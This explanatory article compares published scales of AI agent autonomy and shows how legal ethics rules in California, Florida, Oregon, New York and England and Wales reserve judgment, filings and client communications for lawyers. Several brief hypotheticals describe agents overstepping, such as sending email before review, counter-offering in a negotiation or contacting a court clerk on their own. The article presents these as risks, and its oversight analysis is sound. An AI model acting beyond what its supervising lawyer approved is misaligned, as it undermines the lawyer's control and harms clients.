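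The workers' H levels are also ambiguous. Shao and colleagues call them the levels that workers desire, but asked workers how much collaboration "would be needed to complete this task effectively". A lawyer who answered H3 may have wanted to stay involved, or may have thought that the AI would get things wrong without help. Among workers who voiced concerns about AI in their daily work, 45% cited a lack of trust in its accuracy or reliability, the most common concern, while 23% cited fear for their jobs.

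The experts didn't agree closely with one another either. Their ratings scored 0.51 on a measure where 1 is perfect agreement and 0 is the agreement expected by chance. They were rating the agents of early 2025, and agents have improved so much since then that the ratings are out of date. *From Tool to Agent* (2026) also cautions that studies of this kind examine what workers want from AI rather than what happens once an employer has installed it.

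Other researchers have since used the scale in other ways. *Human-AI Collaboration at Scale* (2026) uses a model to label each of 250,000 conversations by how much control the person kept. *HAS-Bench* (2026) turns the levels into settings, A1 to A5. Each setting fixes the agent's instructions, when it can contact the person and what the person has authority to decide, so researchers can run one task at several levels and compare the results. A level on this scale can therefore describe what a task needs, what a worker wants, what happened in a conversation or how someone has configured an agent. A firm that writes "H3" in its records should note which of these it means.

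For a step table, the scale works better on single steps than on whole jobs. Shao and colleagues chose tasks with many steps, and an H3 for "write a demand letter" would not show whether the lawyer sets the sum or looks up the address. The reasons their survey listed for needing a person may be more useful than the levels. One is that the task "needs validation or oversight to ensure quality". Another is that it involves high-stakes decisions that the worker would like to control. A step that needs validation can go to the agent, with a person in the "checks" column. If the step is a decision that a lawyer wants to control, the lawyer goes under "does".

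## Placing a tool on a published scale

A step table describes one job in one office. Vendors and researchers more often give a tool a single level, but "level 3" means little without the name of the scale. Some scales grade how a person and a computer share a decision. Others grade the part the AI plays, the user's role, or what the technology can do. Scales can also run in opposite directions, since the highest level means the most work for people on the Human Agency Scale but the least on all the scales described below.

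### Scales for machines and cars

Sheridan and Verplank's ten levels grade how a computer and a person share a decision. *An Ontological AI-and-Law Framework for the Autonomous Levels of AI Legal Reasoning* (Eliot, 2020) lists them in a version from Parasuraman and colleagues. At level 4, the computer suggests one option. At level 5, it carries out that option if the person approves, and at level 6, it does so unless the person vetoes it in time. From level 7 up, it acts first, and at level 10, it ignores the person.

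The step from level 5 to level 6 is easy to miss in a product's settings. A level 5 tool holds an email until a lawyer approves it, while a level 6 tool sends it after a set time, which might be ten minutes, unless someone cancels it. If the lawyer is in court all afternoon, the level 6 tool will send the email before the lawyer is back to review it.

The car industry's scale, from SAE International, has six levels, from 0 to 5, based on who drives and who has to step in. At Level 2 the car steers and controls its speed while the driver watches the road. At Level 3 the car does all the driving under certain conditions, but the driver must take over on request. At Level 4 nobody has to respond to such a request while the conditions hold, and Level 5 has no conditions. The conditions may concern the place, the weather or the time of day, so a car may be able to drive itself on one road but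 not on another.

Several scales for AI copy this one. *Artificial Intelligent Disobedience* (Mirsky, 2025) extends it to any artificial agent that works with people. A Level 3 agent works alone in some conditions and can choose when to hand control back, like a surgical robot that stitches a wound but calls the surgeon if there is unexpected bleeding. Handing control back is harder in legal research because a lawyer who takes over a half-finished search first has to read what the agent has read, whereas the surgeon can look at the wound.

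### The part the AI plays

Morris and colleagues (2023), in *Position: Levels of AGI*, mainly grade how capable AI is on the way to artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning AI that can do a wide range of tasks as well as people. They add a separate scale for autonomy:

| Level | The AI's part | Example |
|---|---|---|
| 0, no AI | None | Typing in a text editor |
| 1, tool | Does dull sub-tasks under a person's full control | Checking grammar |
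| 2, consultant | Plays a substantial part, but only when a person calls on it | Summarising a set of documents |
| 3, collaborator | Works as an equal partner on goals and tasks | Training a chess player |
| 4, expert | Leads, while a person gives guidance or does sub-tasks | Advancing scientific discovery |
| 5, agent | Works fully autonomously | Acting as a personal assistant |

Morris and colleagues match each autonomy level with the capability at which it becomes possible or likely. Greater capability "unlocks" a level, but people still choose which level to use. They may use a very capable AI only as a tool, or use no AI at all in an exam. The paper also links risks to the levels, including over-trust at the consultant level, as when a lawyer asks for a summary of 300 emails and never opens the emails.

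*Characterizing AI Agents for Alignment and Governance* (Kasirzadeh and Gabriel, 2025) adapts the driving levels instead. Its scale grades how many tasks the AI performs alone and how closely a person must monitor it. The scale runs from A.0, where the AI can only do what a person dictates, to A.5, where it does everything without oversight. At A.2 the AI performs a range of tasks, but the person must stay engaged and ready to take control. At A.3 it performs most tasks and relies on the person for critical decisions. At A.4 it performs all tasks in certain circumstances, and a person oversees it in others.

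The framework grades three other properties separately from autonomy: efficacy (how much the AI can affect its surroundings), goal complexity, and generality (the range of tasks it can do). AlphaGo, a program that plays the board game Go, and Claude 3.5 Sonnet with connected functions have the same autonomy grade, A.3. But AlphaGo gets only a 1 for efficacy and for generality because it can affect only a game, while Claude, which can operate a browser, gets a 3 for each.

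The efficacy grade depends partly on whether the AI acts in a simulation, through people or on physical objects. A court filing fits none of these well, because an agent that files a motion moves no physical object and needs nobody to pass on its output. An office that used the scheme would need to add a category for computer systems whose records have legal effect.

Another scale, in *Fully Autonomous AI Agents Should Not be Developed* (2025), grades agents by how little user input and developer-written code they need.

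### Five roles for the user

Feng and colleagues grade only the user's role. Each role settles who plans the work and what the user can still do once it has started:

| Level and role | Who plans | Can the user take over? | What control remains |
|---|---|---|---|
| L1, operator | The user | The user is already in charge | The agent acts only when called, or proposes an action and waits |
| L2, collaborator | Both | Yes, at any point | Editing the plan and the agent's work, and passing tasks back and forth |
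| L3, consultant | The agent, with the user's comments | Not directly | Pausing the agent, answering its questions, asking for changes |
| L4, approver | The agent | No | Approving or refusing actions, and choosing beforehand which ones need approval |
| L5, observer | The agent | No | Reading the log and switching the agent off |

The word "consultant" can mislead anyone comparing scales, because Morris and colleagues use it for the AI and Feng and colleagues use it for the user. At Level 2 of the Morris scale, the AI acts only when someone calls on it, whereas at L3 of the Feng scale, it does most of the work.

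Suppose a lawyer asks an agent to find out whether a client can enforce a non-compete agreement against a former salesperson, and to email the client a memo. At every level of autonomy, the request is the same, and the agent has the same model, database of court decisions, word processor and email account.

- At L1, the lawyer decides to start with the state's statute and then look for recent cases. The agent suggests search terms, and summarises a decision when the lawyer clicks a button. The lawyer writes the memo and sends it.
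- At L2, the agent drafts a plan and the lawyer edits it. The lawyer looks into what the salesperson's job involved, the agent collects the case law, and both write in a shared document. When the agent starts collecting cases from the wrong state, the lawyer takes over the search.
- At L3, the agent writes the plan, revises it after the lawyer's comments and does most of the work. Along the way it asks whether the client would rather stop the salesperson or reach a settlement. The lawyer can pause the agent and tell it to drop the wrong state's cases, but can't take over the search.
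- At L4, the lawyer specifies beforehand that the agent needs approval to send email. The agent displays its plan without waiting for comments and chooses the cases itself. It comes back only for the database password and for approval to send the finished memo.
- At L5, the agent does all of this and emails the client. The lawyer can read the log, or switch the agent off.

At L4, the lawyer could easily miss that a memo uses the wrong state's cases. The lawyer sees a finished memo and an approval button, but the choice of state never needed approval because it wasn't an action. Feng and colleagues leave open the related problems of how an agent can reliably tell which actions are consequential and how to stop users from approving things without thinking.

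The line between L2 and L3 is hard to apply to legal work. Feng and colleagues say that an L3 agent may not let its user take control directly or freely edit what it produces. But any lawyer can edit a finished memo in a word processor, so the line makes sense only while the agent is still working.

Feng and colleagues define the "user" as the human or AI that issues the initial request, so an agent that consults a second agent at every turn can be L3 with no person involved. A firm that records an L3 tool should note whether a person or another AI answers its questions.

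### Testing for the level

A vendor can claim any of these levels, so Feng and colleagues propose checking the claim with an "assisted evaluation", which measures the least help an agent needs to reach a set standard.

1. The evaluator chooses some tasks and a threshold, which is the lowest score that counts as a pass.
2. The agent does the tasks alone. If it reaches the threshold on all of them, it is L5.
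3. If it falls short, it does them again with a user who may approve and reject things, as at L4. The next round adds the kind of consultation that L3 involves, and so on until the agent passes.
4. The user keeps a log of the help given, and the evaluator matches that help to a level.

Here are invented scores for a legal research agent, with a threshold of 80%:

| Round | Help from a lawyer | Finding the statute | Checking that cases are still good law | Applying the law to the facts |
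|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | None | 92% | 84% | 58% |
| 2 | Approvals | 94% | 86% | 66% |
| 3 | Approvals and consultation | 94% | 88% | 82% |
| 4 | Full collaboration | 96% | 92% | 88% |

The agent fails the first two rounds because of the last task. It passes in round 3, which would make it L3, and the evaluator could stop there after checking the log. If the lawyer rewrote a paragraph of the agent's answer in that round, that was collaboration, and the pass doesn't count towards L3.

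The result depends heavily on the threshold. At 65% the same agent would be L4, and at 85% it would be L2. It would also be L4 if the evaluator used the average of the three scores, which reaches 82% in round 2. Anyone who quotes a level from such a test should include the tasks and the threshold. For a law office, the separate columns may be more useful than the level, since they show that this agent needs a lawyer mainly to apply the law to the facts.

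The test also fits poorly with Feng and colleagues' view that autonomy is a design decision. If the vendor switches to a better model and the agent then scores above 80% on every task without help, the test rates it L5, even though the lawyer can still pause it, comment and take over as before. An agent that gives its user no way to step in is L5 by design, but the test can't assign it a level if it fails without help. Because the test only measures how much help an agent needs, an office has to look at the product's controls to find out how much help it allows.

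Reaching a verdict of L1 takes five rounds, so Feng and colleagues suggest starting at the level the evaluator expects and moving up or down from there. In law, each round with help would take a lawyer's time. A lawyer who sees the same questions in every round will also learn some of the answers, which would inflate the later scores. Feng and colleagues offer the procedure as a sketch and report no trial of it.

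### Certificates and permission

Feng and colleagues propose that an outside body record the level in an autonomy certificate, a digital document that states the highest level at which an agent may operate, given its model, instructions, functions and environment. The developer submits a working copy of the agent and an "autonomy case", which is evidence that the agent behaves at the claimed level and no higher. The outside body, which could be a government institute, a nonprofit or a company, runs its own private tests. It then either issues the certificate or asks for a better agent or better evidence.

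A change to the agent or its environment can void the certificate. Feng and colleagues mention a new function that can alter a database, and a move from a document editor to a shared whiteboard. For a legal research agent, the change might be a new model, an added email function, or a move from published decisions to client files. The developer would have to apply again, although a minor update might be approved faster.

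Law firms would often make such changes themselves. A firm that connected its own email system to a certified research agent could void the certificate without the vendor knowing.

A certificate would also limit only the agent's independence. Feng and colleagues consider the risks similar for an L5 agent that can earn money on its own and an L4 agent that can do so after one simple approval. An L4 certificate would therefore do little to reduce risk in an office where people approve whatever the agent proposes.

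Later proposals tie each level to continuing evidence. *Soei* (2026), which covers programming agents, grants a level for one class of tasks and withdraws it automatically if new results cross a set limit, for example after a model upgrade. *Trust Before Autonomy* (2026) adapts Feng and colleagues' roles to agents that analyse satellite images in a crisis, and includes a trial stage in which the agent works on live events but nobody releases its output. A law firm could similarly have an agent write memos on a few current cases and compare them with the lawyers' own.

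Even with a certificate, a firm has to decide how much it will permit. Zheng and colleagues grade exactly this, on a scale from A1 to A5 with a nickname for the person's part at each level:

| Level | Nickname | What the organisation permits |
|---|---|---|
| A1 | Hands on | The agent does a limited task when a person calls it |
| A2 | Instructions on | The agent advises, and people carry out every action |
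| A3 | Eyes on | The agent acts, but a person approves the action, or someone can reverse it or limit the damage |
| A4 | Mind on | People set goals and limits beforehand and don't approve single actions |
| A5 | Mind off | People set policies, and the agent decides and acts within them |

To choose a level, the organisation first works out the highest one the agent's capability allows. It then asks whether the risk is acceptable, and moves down if it isn't. If the risk is too high even at A1, the application needs a redesign.

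Unlike Feng and colleagues' scale, Zheng and colleagues' scale takes consequences into account. An agent that relabels documents without asking can be A3, because someone can restore the old labels. An agent that emails the other side without asking would normally be A4. Zheng and colleagues' levels are therefore better for a firm's internal rules, while Feng and colleagues' levels describe more precisely what the user does.

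### Scales made for lawyers

Eliot's scale grades AI legal reasoning from Level 0 to Level 6. Word processors and online document stores are Level 1. Plain-language search and software that predicts case outcomes are Level 2, and Level 3 is "semi-autonomous". A Level 4 system can reason alone within one domain of law. Eliot modeled this limit on the set conditions in the driving scale. Level 5 covers all domains, and Level 6 exceeds human ability.

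Eliot intends the levels to describe the state of the technology, so a firm that does a job by hand is not at Level 0 if software for the job exists. But *Shedding Light on Artificial Intelligence in the Law*, Eliot's short summary of the scale, also uses the levels to compare two imaginary products for document review, one at Level 2 and the other at Level 3. A buyer can tell from the levels that the second is more autonomous, but not which one finds more of the relevant documents or whether a lawyer sees the privileged ones before they are sent out.

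The boundaries are also imprecise. Eliot suggests judging borderline cases by what seems reasonable, and admits that nobody has settled what counts as a domain. Someone could pick a domain so narrow that autonomy within it is nearly trivial, and then claim Level 4 for a program that calculates reply deadlines for a single court.

*How Autonomous is Your Legal AI Assistant?* (Lewis, 2023) sets out a scale that covers only contract review and drafting. Lewis is the chief executive of LegalOn, which sells contract-review software. At Level 1 the software recognises contract and clause types, and at Level 2 it extracts information from them, such as how long an agreement lasts. At Level 3 it finds problems and drafts solutions, which a lawyer must review and approve. At Level 4 it handles some contracts without line-by-line review, and at Level 5 it handles all of them. Lewis placed LegalOn's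 own product at Level 3, the highest then available, and conceded that the exercise was "somewhat self-serving".

The first two levels of LegalOn's scale describe kinds of work, and the upper three describe how closely a lawyer supervises. A program that extracts renewal dates from 50,000 contracts overnight would be Level 2 even if nobody checked the dates. Lewis treats accuracy separately and warns that it varies widely at Levels 1 to 3. Two Level 3 products may therefore need very different amounts of correction.

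Martin (2025), writing in the Thomson Reuters Institute column *The AI Law Professor*, applies five stages from a leaked OpenAI memo to legal work: chatbots, reasoners, agents, innovators and organizations. The stages grade capability more than permission. In Martin's account, a reasoner can work through a problem in which federal and state rules overlap, and an innovator can devise new legal theories. Neither ability determines who approves the work. An innovator that displayed its theory only on request, and then waited, would be at stage 4 but only L1 on Feng and colleagues' scale. The agent and organization stages do involve less supervision, since a true agent would track deadlines and start filings without waiting for instructions, but the stages don't specify who could stop it.

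Martin names two products from mid-2025, Operator (an OpenAI agent that uses a web browser) and the Manus agent, as early examples of stage 3. Feng and colleagues, however, put Operator at L2 and Manus at L4. Both could carry out a series of actions, which is enough for stage 3, but they left their users with different roles.

### One tool on three scales

A hypothetical agent reviews confidentiality agreements for a company. An in-house lawyer uploads a customer's draft. The agent compares it with the company's standard terms, rewrites some clauses and prepares a reply, which the lawyer approves or rejects before it goes out. The table shows the agent's level on three scales, both as described and after either of two changes.

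| Arrangement | Morris and colleagues | Feng and colleagues | LegalOn |
|---|---|---|---|
| As described | 2, consultant | L4, approver | 3 |
| The agent starts by itself when a draft arrives by email | 4, expert | L4, approver | 3 |
| The lawyer uploads the draft, but nobody approves the reply | 2, consultant | L5, observer | 4 |

The placements differ because Morris and colleagues' levels depend on who starts and leads the work, Feng and colleagues' on what the user does during it, and LegalOn's on whether a lawyer has to check the contract. Sending replies that no lawyer has read is the change that matters most to the company, but it doesn't change the agent's level on Morris and colleagues' scale. Some of these placements are debatable. For example, the agent does nearly all the work even in the first row, so one could call it an expert from the start.

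Converting a level from one scale to another can also introduce errors. *The 2025 AI Agent Index* treats Kasirzadeh and Gabriel's A.3 as equivalent to Feng and colleagues' L2. But at A.3 the AI does most of the tasks and the person makes the critical decisions, which sounds more like L3.

### What a single number leaves out

*Mind The Gap* (2026) rejects the whole idea of levels of autonomy as a fallacy because it puts a chatbot and an agent that calls functions by itself on one continuous scale, as if the two differed only in degree. On this view, autonomy simply means that no human confirmation step comes between the model's output and the execution of a function call.

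That definition is useful for an inventory because a firm can apply it to each connected function. For instance, sending an email might need confirmation, while searching a database does not. But this yes-or-no test covers only actions, while levels also capture how much a person influences the reasoning. The non-compete agent could need the same confirmation to send its memo at L3 and at L4, but the lawyer would have much less influence on its reasoning at L4.

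A more moderate complaint is that one number merges what a tool can read, what it can do and who oversees it. This is a fair criticism of anyone who treats a level as a measure of risk, because a level can't replace the grid of access and actions. It is less fair to Feng and colleagues, who grade only the user's role and separate autonomy from the capacity to act. It is also less fair to *Autonomy and Agency in Agentic AI* (2026), which concerns regulated work and builds on that separation. Kasirzadeh and Gabriel's four grades capture more than one number, but none records which files an agent can open.

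### Levels that change with the settings

The other main objection is that a product doesn't have a single level. The best evidence is *The 2025 AI Agent Index*, which applied the five-role scale to 30 products and found that most operate across a range. Kevin Feng, the scale's first author, was one of the index's compilers. Within one product, ordinary chat may be L1 and the "deep research" mode anywhere from L3 to L5. ChatGPT Agent runs from L2 to L4. HubSpot's Breeze, which companies use to build their own agents, is L1 to L3 while someone designs an agent and L5 once a change in the company's data can trigger that agent automatically. Breeze requires approval for actions by default, but agents that start automatically can run without it.

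The compilers worked from public documents and demonstrations and didn't test the agents. The ranges therefore show what the products allow, and a particular customer's settings may be anywhere within them. The compilers also warn that when one chat window covers everything from answering a question to acting on a website, users may not anticipate which request will have real consequences.

A level can describe a product in one setting on one kind of task, but not the product as a whole. A firm's record might read "Feng L3, research mode, published decisions only, email off, checked 1 December 2026". If someone turns email on a week later, the entry is out of date, even though the product's name and advertised level haven't changed.

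## Which steps the rules reserve for lawyers

A law firm can decide most entries in a step table itself, but professional rules fix some of them. These rules require a lawyer to exercise the legal judgment in a case, protect what the client has disclosed and take responsibility for whatever is submitted to the court.

In the United States, the usual starting point is Formal Opinion 512, which the American Bar Association (ABA) issued in 2024. According to the summary in the Alabama State Bar's *Artificial Intelligence Use* (2026), lawyers remain fully responsible for their client work, whether or not AI helped create it. Alabama's bar takes the same view of AI agents in its own advisory opinion. It considers that AI creates no new duties, and that existing ones such as competence, confidentiality and supervision apply in a new setting.

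Statutes, court rulings and official rules of conduct are binding. Opinions and guidance from bar associations are advisory, and the ABA cannot discipline anyone. However, a lawyer who ignores an advisory opinion may still break the binding rule it interprets. Some texts are still only proposals.

### California's ban on delegating the practice of law

California is one of the first US states to regulate lawyers' use of generative AI by statute. Governor Gavin Newsom signed Senate Bill 574 on 30 September 2026, and Carolino (2026), in *California bill explicitly regulates attorneys’ generative AI use*, gives 1 January 2027 as the date when it starts to apply. GovBuddy's *SB 574* (2026) reproduces the final text. From that date, a lawyer:

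- may not delegate the practice of law to generative AI;
- may enter confidential, personal identifying or other nonpublic information only into a system that restricts access to the lawyer and to authorised people with a duty to keep it confidential;
- must take reasonable steps to verify what the AI produces, including every citation, and to correct errors in anything the lawyer uses;
- must tell the court about the use of generative AI for all documents submitted to it, a duty that Carolino's summary omits;
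- must personally verify every citation in a court filing for which the lawyer is responsible, even if a colleague supplied it.

The statute has no separate rules for agents. Its definition of generative AI covers systems that can generate text resembling their training data, so it includes agents built on language models.

The statute also does not define delegation, and two early accounts of the ban differ. *Newsom Signs First-in-the-Nation AI Worker and Consumer Protections* (2026), a news report based on material from the governor's office, describes a ban on handing AI "core legal work such as drafting briefs". The law firm Holland & Knight, which Carolino quotes, thinks AI may help with research, drafting, discovery review and correspondence as long as lawyers remain responsible for the legal judgment and analysis.

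The text fits the law firm's reading better. A legislature that wanted to keep AI out of briefs is unlikely to have told lawyers to disclose AI use in court documents and to verify the citations AI provides. The same statute forbids arbitrators to delegate "any part of their decisionmaking process", much stricter wording than it uses for lawyers. But neither account explains how much of a brief an agent can write before the lawyer who signs it has delegated the work.

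The duty to verify could change the earlier step table for the demand letter. In the delegated setting, the agent works out the last date for suing and nobody has to check it. From January, a California lawyer will have to take reasonable steps to verify that date. The agent can still calculate it, but the "checks" column for that step can no longer be empty.

### Legal judgment and advice

The State Bar of California's *Practical Guidance for the Use of Generative Artificial Intelligence* (2026) covers agents in much more detail. It is advisory, but it interprets binding rules. It replaces guidance from November 2023 and addresses agents at the request of the California Supreme Court.

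Under this guidance, a competent lawyer must catch invented cases, keep control of strategy and make the final professional judgments. An agent can weaken that control even without making an error, if it decides which issues matter most and what order to take the legal steps in, and the lawyer follows along. Lawyers therefore may not let an agent make substantive legal determinations, communicate legal advice or act as a representative "without meaningful lawyer supervision and review".

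Under that wording, an agent can still do legal analysis. For example, it might conclude that a claim is too old to bring, as long as a lawyer examines the conclusion before anyone relies on it. To supervise the agent, the lawyer has to know how autonomous it is, when it can act without a prompt, which data it can read and what safeguards it has. An inventory of the agent's access and actions provides much of this information. The State Bar expects lawyers to reassess a system periodically, because updates can change it, and when they use it for a new kind of legal task.

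A partner's instruction does not excuse junior lawyers who misuse an agent. They must judge for themselves whether the use is consistent with their duties, and must not go ahead if it isn't.

The Washington State Bar Association's *Artificial Intelligence-Enabled Tools in Law Practice* (2025), an advisory opinion, shows how a checkpoint can fail. Amanda, a fictional junior associate, has an AI tool draft a crucial motion, makes minor edits and passes it to a partner. When the partner asks about her research, she says only that she used advanced AI technology. The partner sees the motion before the court does but never learns that nobody has checked the cases. According to the opinion, her supervisor might also have broken the rules.

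The Florida Bar may go further than California. Under a proposed advisory opinion, AI agents should never do work that calls for a lawyer's own judgment (Robert, 2026, *Florida Bar takes aim at agentic AI in new proposed guidelines*). An ethics committee is due to vote on the opinion in the week of 7 December 2026, and if it approves, a final vote will probably follow in the spring.

Florida's draft, read literally, is stricter because a lawyer's review would not make such work acceptable. Its effect then depends largely on which activities call for a lawyer's own judgment. Deciding which of two precedents better fits a client's facts surely does, and a legal research agent makes choices like that whenever it writes a memo.

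Intake agents raise a further problem because they talk to prospective clients without a lawyer present. In February 2026 the Oregon State Bar published an advisory opinion, Formal Opinion 2026-208, on whether firms may use them. Its answer, according to NWSidebar's *New Oregon State Bar Opinion on Using AI Agents for Client Intake*, is "Yes, qualified." The firm has to understand how the agent reacts to particular prompts and monitor it so that it doesn't appear to take someone on as a client, promise services the firm can't deliver or guarantee a result. Disclaimers may deal with some of these risks, but not necessarily all.

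The hypothetical intake agent described earlier emails people to confirm receipt or ask for missing documents, and Oregon's opinion seems to allow both. But if someone asks the agent whether it is too late to sue, a useful answer would probably be legal advice. In California, the agent should pass that question to a lawyer. Florida's draft would also require firms to tell clients when they are communicating with an AI program.

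### Sending client information out

The State Bar of California says lawyers have to supervise an AI system more closely the more it can read and the more autonomy it has. These are the same two properties that an inventory and a scale of autonomy record. The State Bar distinguishes a tool that only answers prompts, a tool connected to other applications and data, and an agent with continuing access and freedom to act. Lawyers also have to limit what an agent can read.

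Under the guidance, lawyers may not let an agent send client information outside the firm by itself "without appropriate safeguards and human review". This covers automated messages, filings and data transfers. Even if the software has safeguards, a person must also review what it sends. A tool that sends an email after ten minutes unless someone cancels it would not meet this requirement if nobody had looked at the email.

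It is less clear whether a person has to read every message. A firm might argue that a lawyer who approves the fixed wording of an appointment reminder has reviewed all the reminders. But that lawyer would not notice if the agent filled in the wrong date or sent the reminder to the wrong client.

Client information also leaves the firm when someone types it into a vendor's system. Senate Bill 574 allows this only if the system restricts who can access the information, whether or not the firm pays for the product. The bill's list of personal identifying information includes the addresses and phone numbers of parties and witnesses, so even a list of people to interview can go only into a system with restricted access.

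The Solicitors Regulation Authority gives similar guidance in *Misuse of AI* (2026), a warning notice for solicitors in England and Wales. Solicitors should enter client information only into systems with appropriate contractual, technical and organisational safeguards, because both free and paid products can expose it. The notice cites a tribunal's view that putting client letters into a tool such as ChatGPT places them in the public domain. The client may then permanently lose the right to keep the letters from the other side.

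Florida's draft would have lawyers warn clients that their own chats with an outside AI service may not be privileged.

### Dealing with opponents and witnesses

Under Florida's draft, agents should never negotiate claims or take depositions, in which a lawyer questions a witness under oath before trial. Robert describes the ban as covering the bargaining and the questioning themselves, so an agent could presumably still estimate what a claim is worth or suggest questions for a witness, if a lawyer then made the decisions.

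An agent assigned to send a letter can easily end up negotiating. In the demand-letter example, the lawyer chooses the sum and approves the letter, and the agent only sends it. But if the customer offered half the money and the agent replied with its own counter-offer, the agent would be negotiating.

California's guidance applies a general rule instead of such a list. Under that rule, an agent may not act as a representative without meaningful supervision and review, but it might be able to propose terms to an opponent if a lawyer approved each message. Florida's draft seems to rule out negotiation by an agent even if a lawyer supervises it closely.

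Sometimes a firm gives an agent contact with outsiders without really deciding to. Florida's draft describes an agent with broad access that manages a lawyer's calendar. The agent could assign other agents to read the lawyer's email, record and transcribe meetings, notify the people invited and propose agendas. Each of these tasks has its own risks, so a step table with a single row for "manage the calendar" would hide most of those risks. The draft would also have lawyers tell clients when an agent is recording their conversations.

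### Filing with a court

The rules are clearest on court filings. Under California's guidance, a lawyer must review and approve every document before it goes to the court. Lawyers may not let AI file documents autonomously, communicate with the court or make representations on their behalf. A lawyer whose AI agent emailed a court clerk on its own to ask for a later hearing date would break this rule, even though the message involves little law.

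The guidance doesn't directly address an agent that uploads a document after a lawyer has approved the exact text. The ban is on autonomous filing, so such an upload seems permissible if the agent can't change anything after the approval. A step table could then list the agent under "does", but it would always have to list a lawyer under "checks", and that check would have to happen before the filing takes effect.

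Senate Bill 574 adds a binding duty for lawyers to verify citations personally, and courts may sanction violations. Holland & Knight points out that the duty covers every citation in a filing, including those from a research service or an old brief. A paralegal or a second AI tool can help, but the responsible lawyer must still verify the citations. For AI output in general, the firm suggests that lawyers may need to confirm that an authority exists, is still good law and supports the point they cite it for.

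In California, a lawyer's duty to verify each citation personally seems not to apply to discovery motions, which are disputes about what evidence each side must hand over. The duty belongs to a section of the Code of Civil Procedure that doesn't cover these motions. A lawyer who files one must still take reasonable steps to verify AI output.

### Who may conduct litigation in England and Wales

In England and Wales, the Legal Services Act 2007 reserves certain legal activities for authorised people. One is the conduct of litigation, which broadly means starting a court case and taking it forward. Doing this without being entitled to is a criminal offence.

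In the *Mazur* case, the High Court ruled that staff without authorisation could support a solicitor who conducts litigation, but could not conduct it themselves under a solicitor's supervision. CILEX, the professional body for legal executives, appealed. In March 2026 the Court of Appeal overturned the ruling and, according to the New Law Journal, held that this distinction was wrong.

The Court of Appeal's binding ruling centrally holds that an unauthorised person may perform any task within the conduct of litigation for an authorised individual, such as a solicitor, who retains responsibility for it (quoted in Crowther, Williams and Brain, 2026, *Mazur decision*). The law then treats the solicitor as the person conducting the litigation. The solicitor has to provide proper direction, management, supervision and control, according to Herbert Smith Freehills Kramer's *Court of Appeal confirms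 unauthorised individuals can lawfully perform tasks*. Brick Court Chambers says this does not require express instructions in each case, and that the court left the details of supervision to the regulators.

The Court of Appeal's ruling concerns what an "unauthorised person" may do, and it is unclear how it applies to AI agents. While the High Court's decision was still in force, the Law Society, which represents solicitors, asked whether AI could legitimately make key decisions that would amount to conducting litigation if a person made them (Legal Futures, *Law Society calls for urgent SRA advice on impact of Mazur*). The Court of Appeal's ruling does not settle this question. The conduct of litigation still has no settled meaning, so it can be hard to tell which decisions count (LexisNexis, 2026).

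The Solicitors Regulation Authority states in its warning notice that AI has no separate legal personality and that solicitors are accountable for their work however they prepared it. Its *Agentic AI in legal services* adds that authorised individuals must ensure appropriate review and supervision of what AI produces. Neither text bans AI agents. The regulator has authorised Garfield AI, which it describes as the first AI-driven law firm, to help businesses recover debts of up to £10,000.

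After *Mazur* the regulator also revised its guidance on supervising staff. Legal Futures' *SRA rewrites supervision guidance after Mazur ruling* explains that solicitors may delegate single tasks or set up a defined process, provided staff refer non-standard issues upwards. The second method could suit an AI agent, which might, for instance, prepare debt claims by a fixed procedure and stop when a debtor disputes the debt. The guidance also lets firms use AI to support supervision, but an authorised individual must remain accountable for the process and the work.

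The regulator warns that it may take action if an unauthorised person makes the substantive decisions, sets strategy, or deals with courts and opponents as though responsible for the case. A firm that let an AI agent do these things would struggle to show that a solicitor was in control. The guidance and the warning notice are advisory, but solicitors who ignore the notice risk disciplinary action.

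Barristers, who do much of the advocacy in court, have a separate regulator, the Bar Standards Board (2026), which issued advisory guidance on AI on 18 May. The Board supports using AI where it improves a barrister's practice or service to clients. But Legal Cheek (2026) reports that the Board places court submissions, drafting and agents at the high-risk end of its scale, and advises barristers to approach agents with "absolute caution".

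### Reviewing every step or only the result

Stephens (2026) argues in *California's proposed AI ethics rules have a blind spot for agentic AI* that duties of this kind fit agents badly. Stephens works for Steno, a company that sells services to lawyers. The article, written in July, discusses proposed amendments to California's binding rules of conduct, one of which would require lawyers to "independently review, verify, and exercise professional judgment regarding any output" that they use for a client.

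Stephens sees a problem with either reading of "output" in the California rule. If it means the finished document, the lawyer may miss errors in the agent's earlier work. If it includes every intermediate decision, the lawyer has to redo the job by hand and the agent has saved no time. Stephens calls the first reading the most natural but later argues that the rule suggests the second. The claim that California would make lawyers audit every step is therefore weakly supported, but both readings do pose a problem.

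Confirming that cited authorities exist does not show whether an answer is complete. Drozdov and colleagues gave an agent a question about a trailer lease, and its answer missed a required point. A reviewer who only checked that the authorities existed would have found nothing wrong. Repeating all 38 tool calls might have revealed the gap, but it would have meant doing the research again.

Stephens also argues that California's supervision rules, 5.1 and 5.3, were designed for human staff. It is unclear who supervises an agent that runs overnight, or what adequate supervision means for software that works faster than people. Stephens expects that if the draft stays as it is, firms with offices in several states may apply California's limits everywhere, or lawyers may ignore the rules and use agents. An exception that makes a thorough check of the final output sufficient could avoid both outcomes.

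The bars have dealt with the point about human staff in different ways. The State Bar of California's guidance bases the duty to supervise agents on the duty of competence, so it doesn't have to treat an agent as a member of staff. Oregon's opinion uses Rule 5.3, but has the lawyer supervise the company that provides the agent, rather than the agent as an "assistant".

The New York State Bar Association's *Legal Ethics Guidelines for Lawyers’ Use of Artificial Intelligence* (2026), which its House of Delegates approved on 31 October, has a separate guideline, 9E, for agentic AI and systems authorized to act. Guideline 9D covers the supervision of nonlawyers, vendors and automated systems. The guidelines are advisory.

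The rules are less clear about how much a lawyer has to review. Under California's guidance, lawyers should verify what the system produces, understand how it retrieves information and commonly fails, and add controls as its autonomy increases. The guidance doesn't call for retracing every search, but it makes lawyers responsible for reviewing and approving "all outputs, decisions, advice, and filings". It doesn't specify whether "decisions" includes, for example, an agent's choice to search one state's cases and not another's. The guidance lets lawyers charge for time spent reviewing AI output, which weakens the economic objection to review where clients pay by the hour.

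The Solicitors Regulation Authority's *Effective supervision* is more specific, although it concerns human staff. For high-risk work, a supervisor might need some awareness of every file. For standardised, low-risk work, a small sample may be enough if it includes work that the supervised person didn't ask anyone to look at. In advisory or transactional work, the supervisor might need to see only the final product, but should be able to follow more complex matters as they develop. The regulator would not accept a solicitor with a caseload supervising ten paralegals and reviewing their work only every few months.

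This approach seems more workable for agents than either of Stephens's readings. A lawyer could check the agent's work at a few points, such as the question it set out to answer, the sources it selected and its conclusion. The lawyer could also sample work that the agent hadn't flagged. However, the English guidance lets a supervisor check less of the work of someone who has long done similar work well. An agent's record may mean little after its vendor changes the model, and the guidance has no rule for that.

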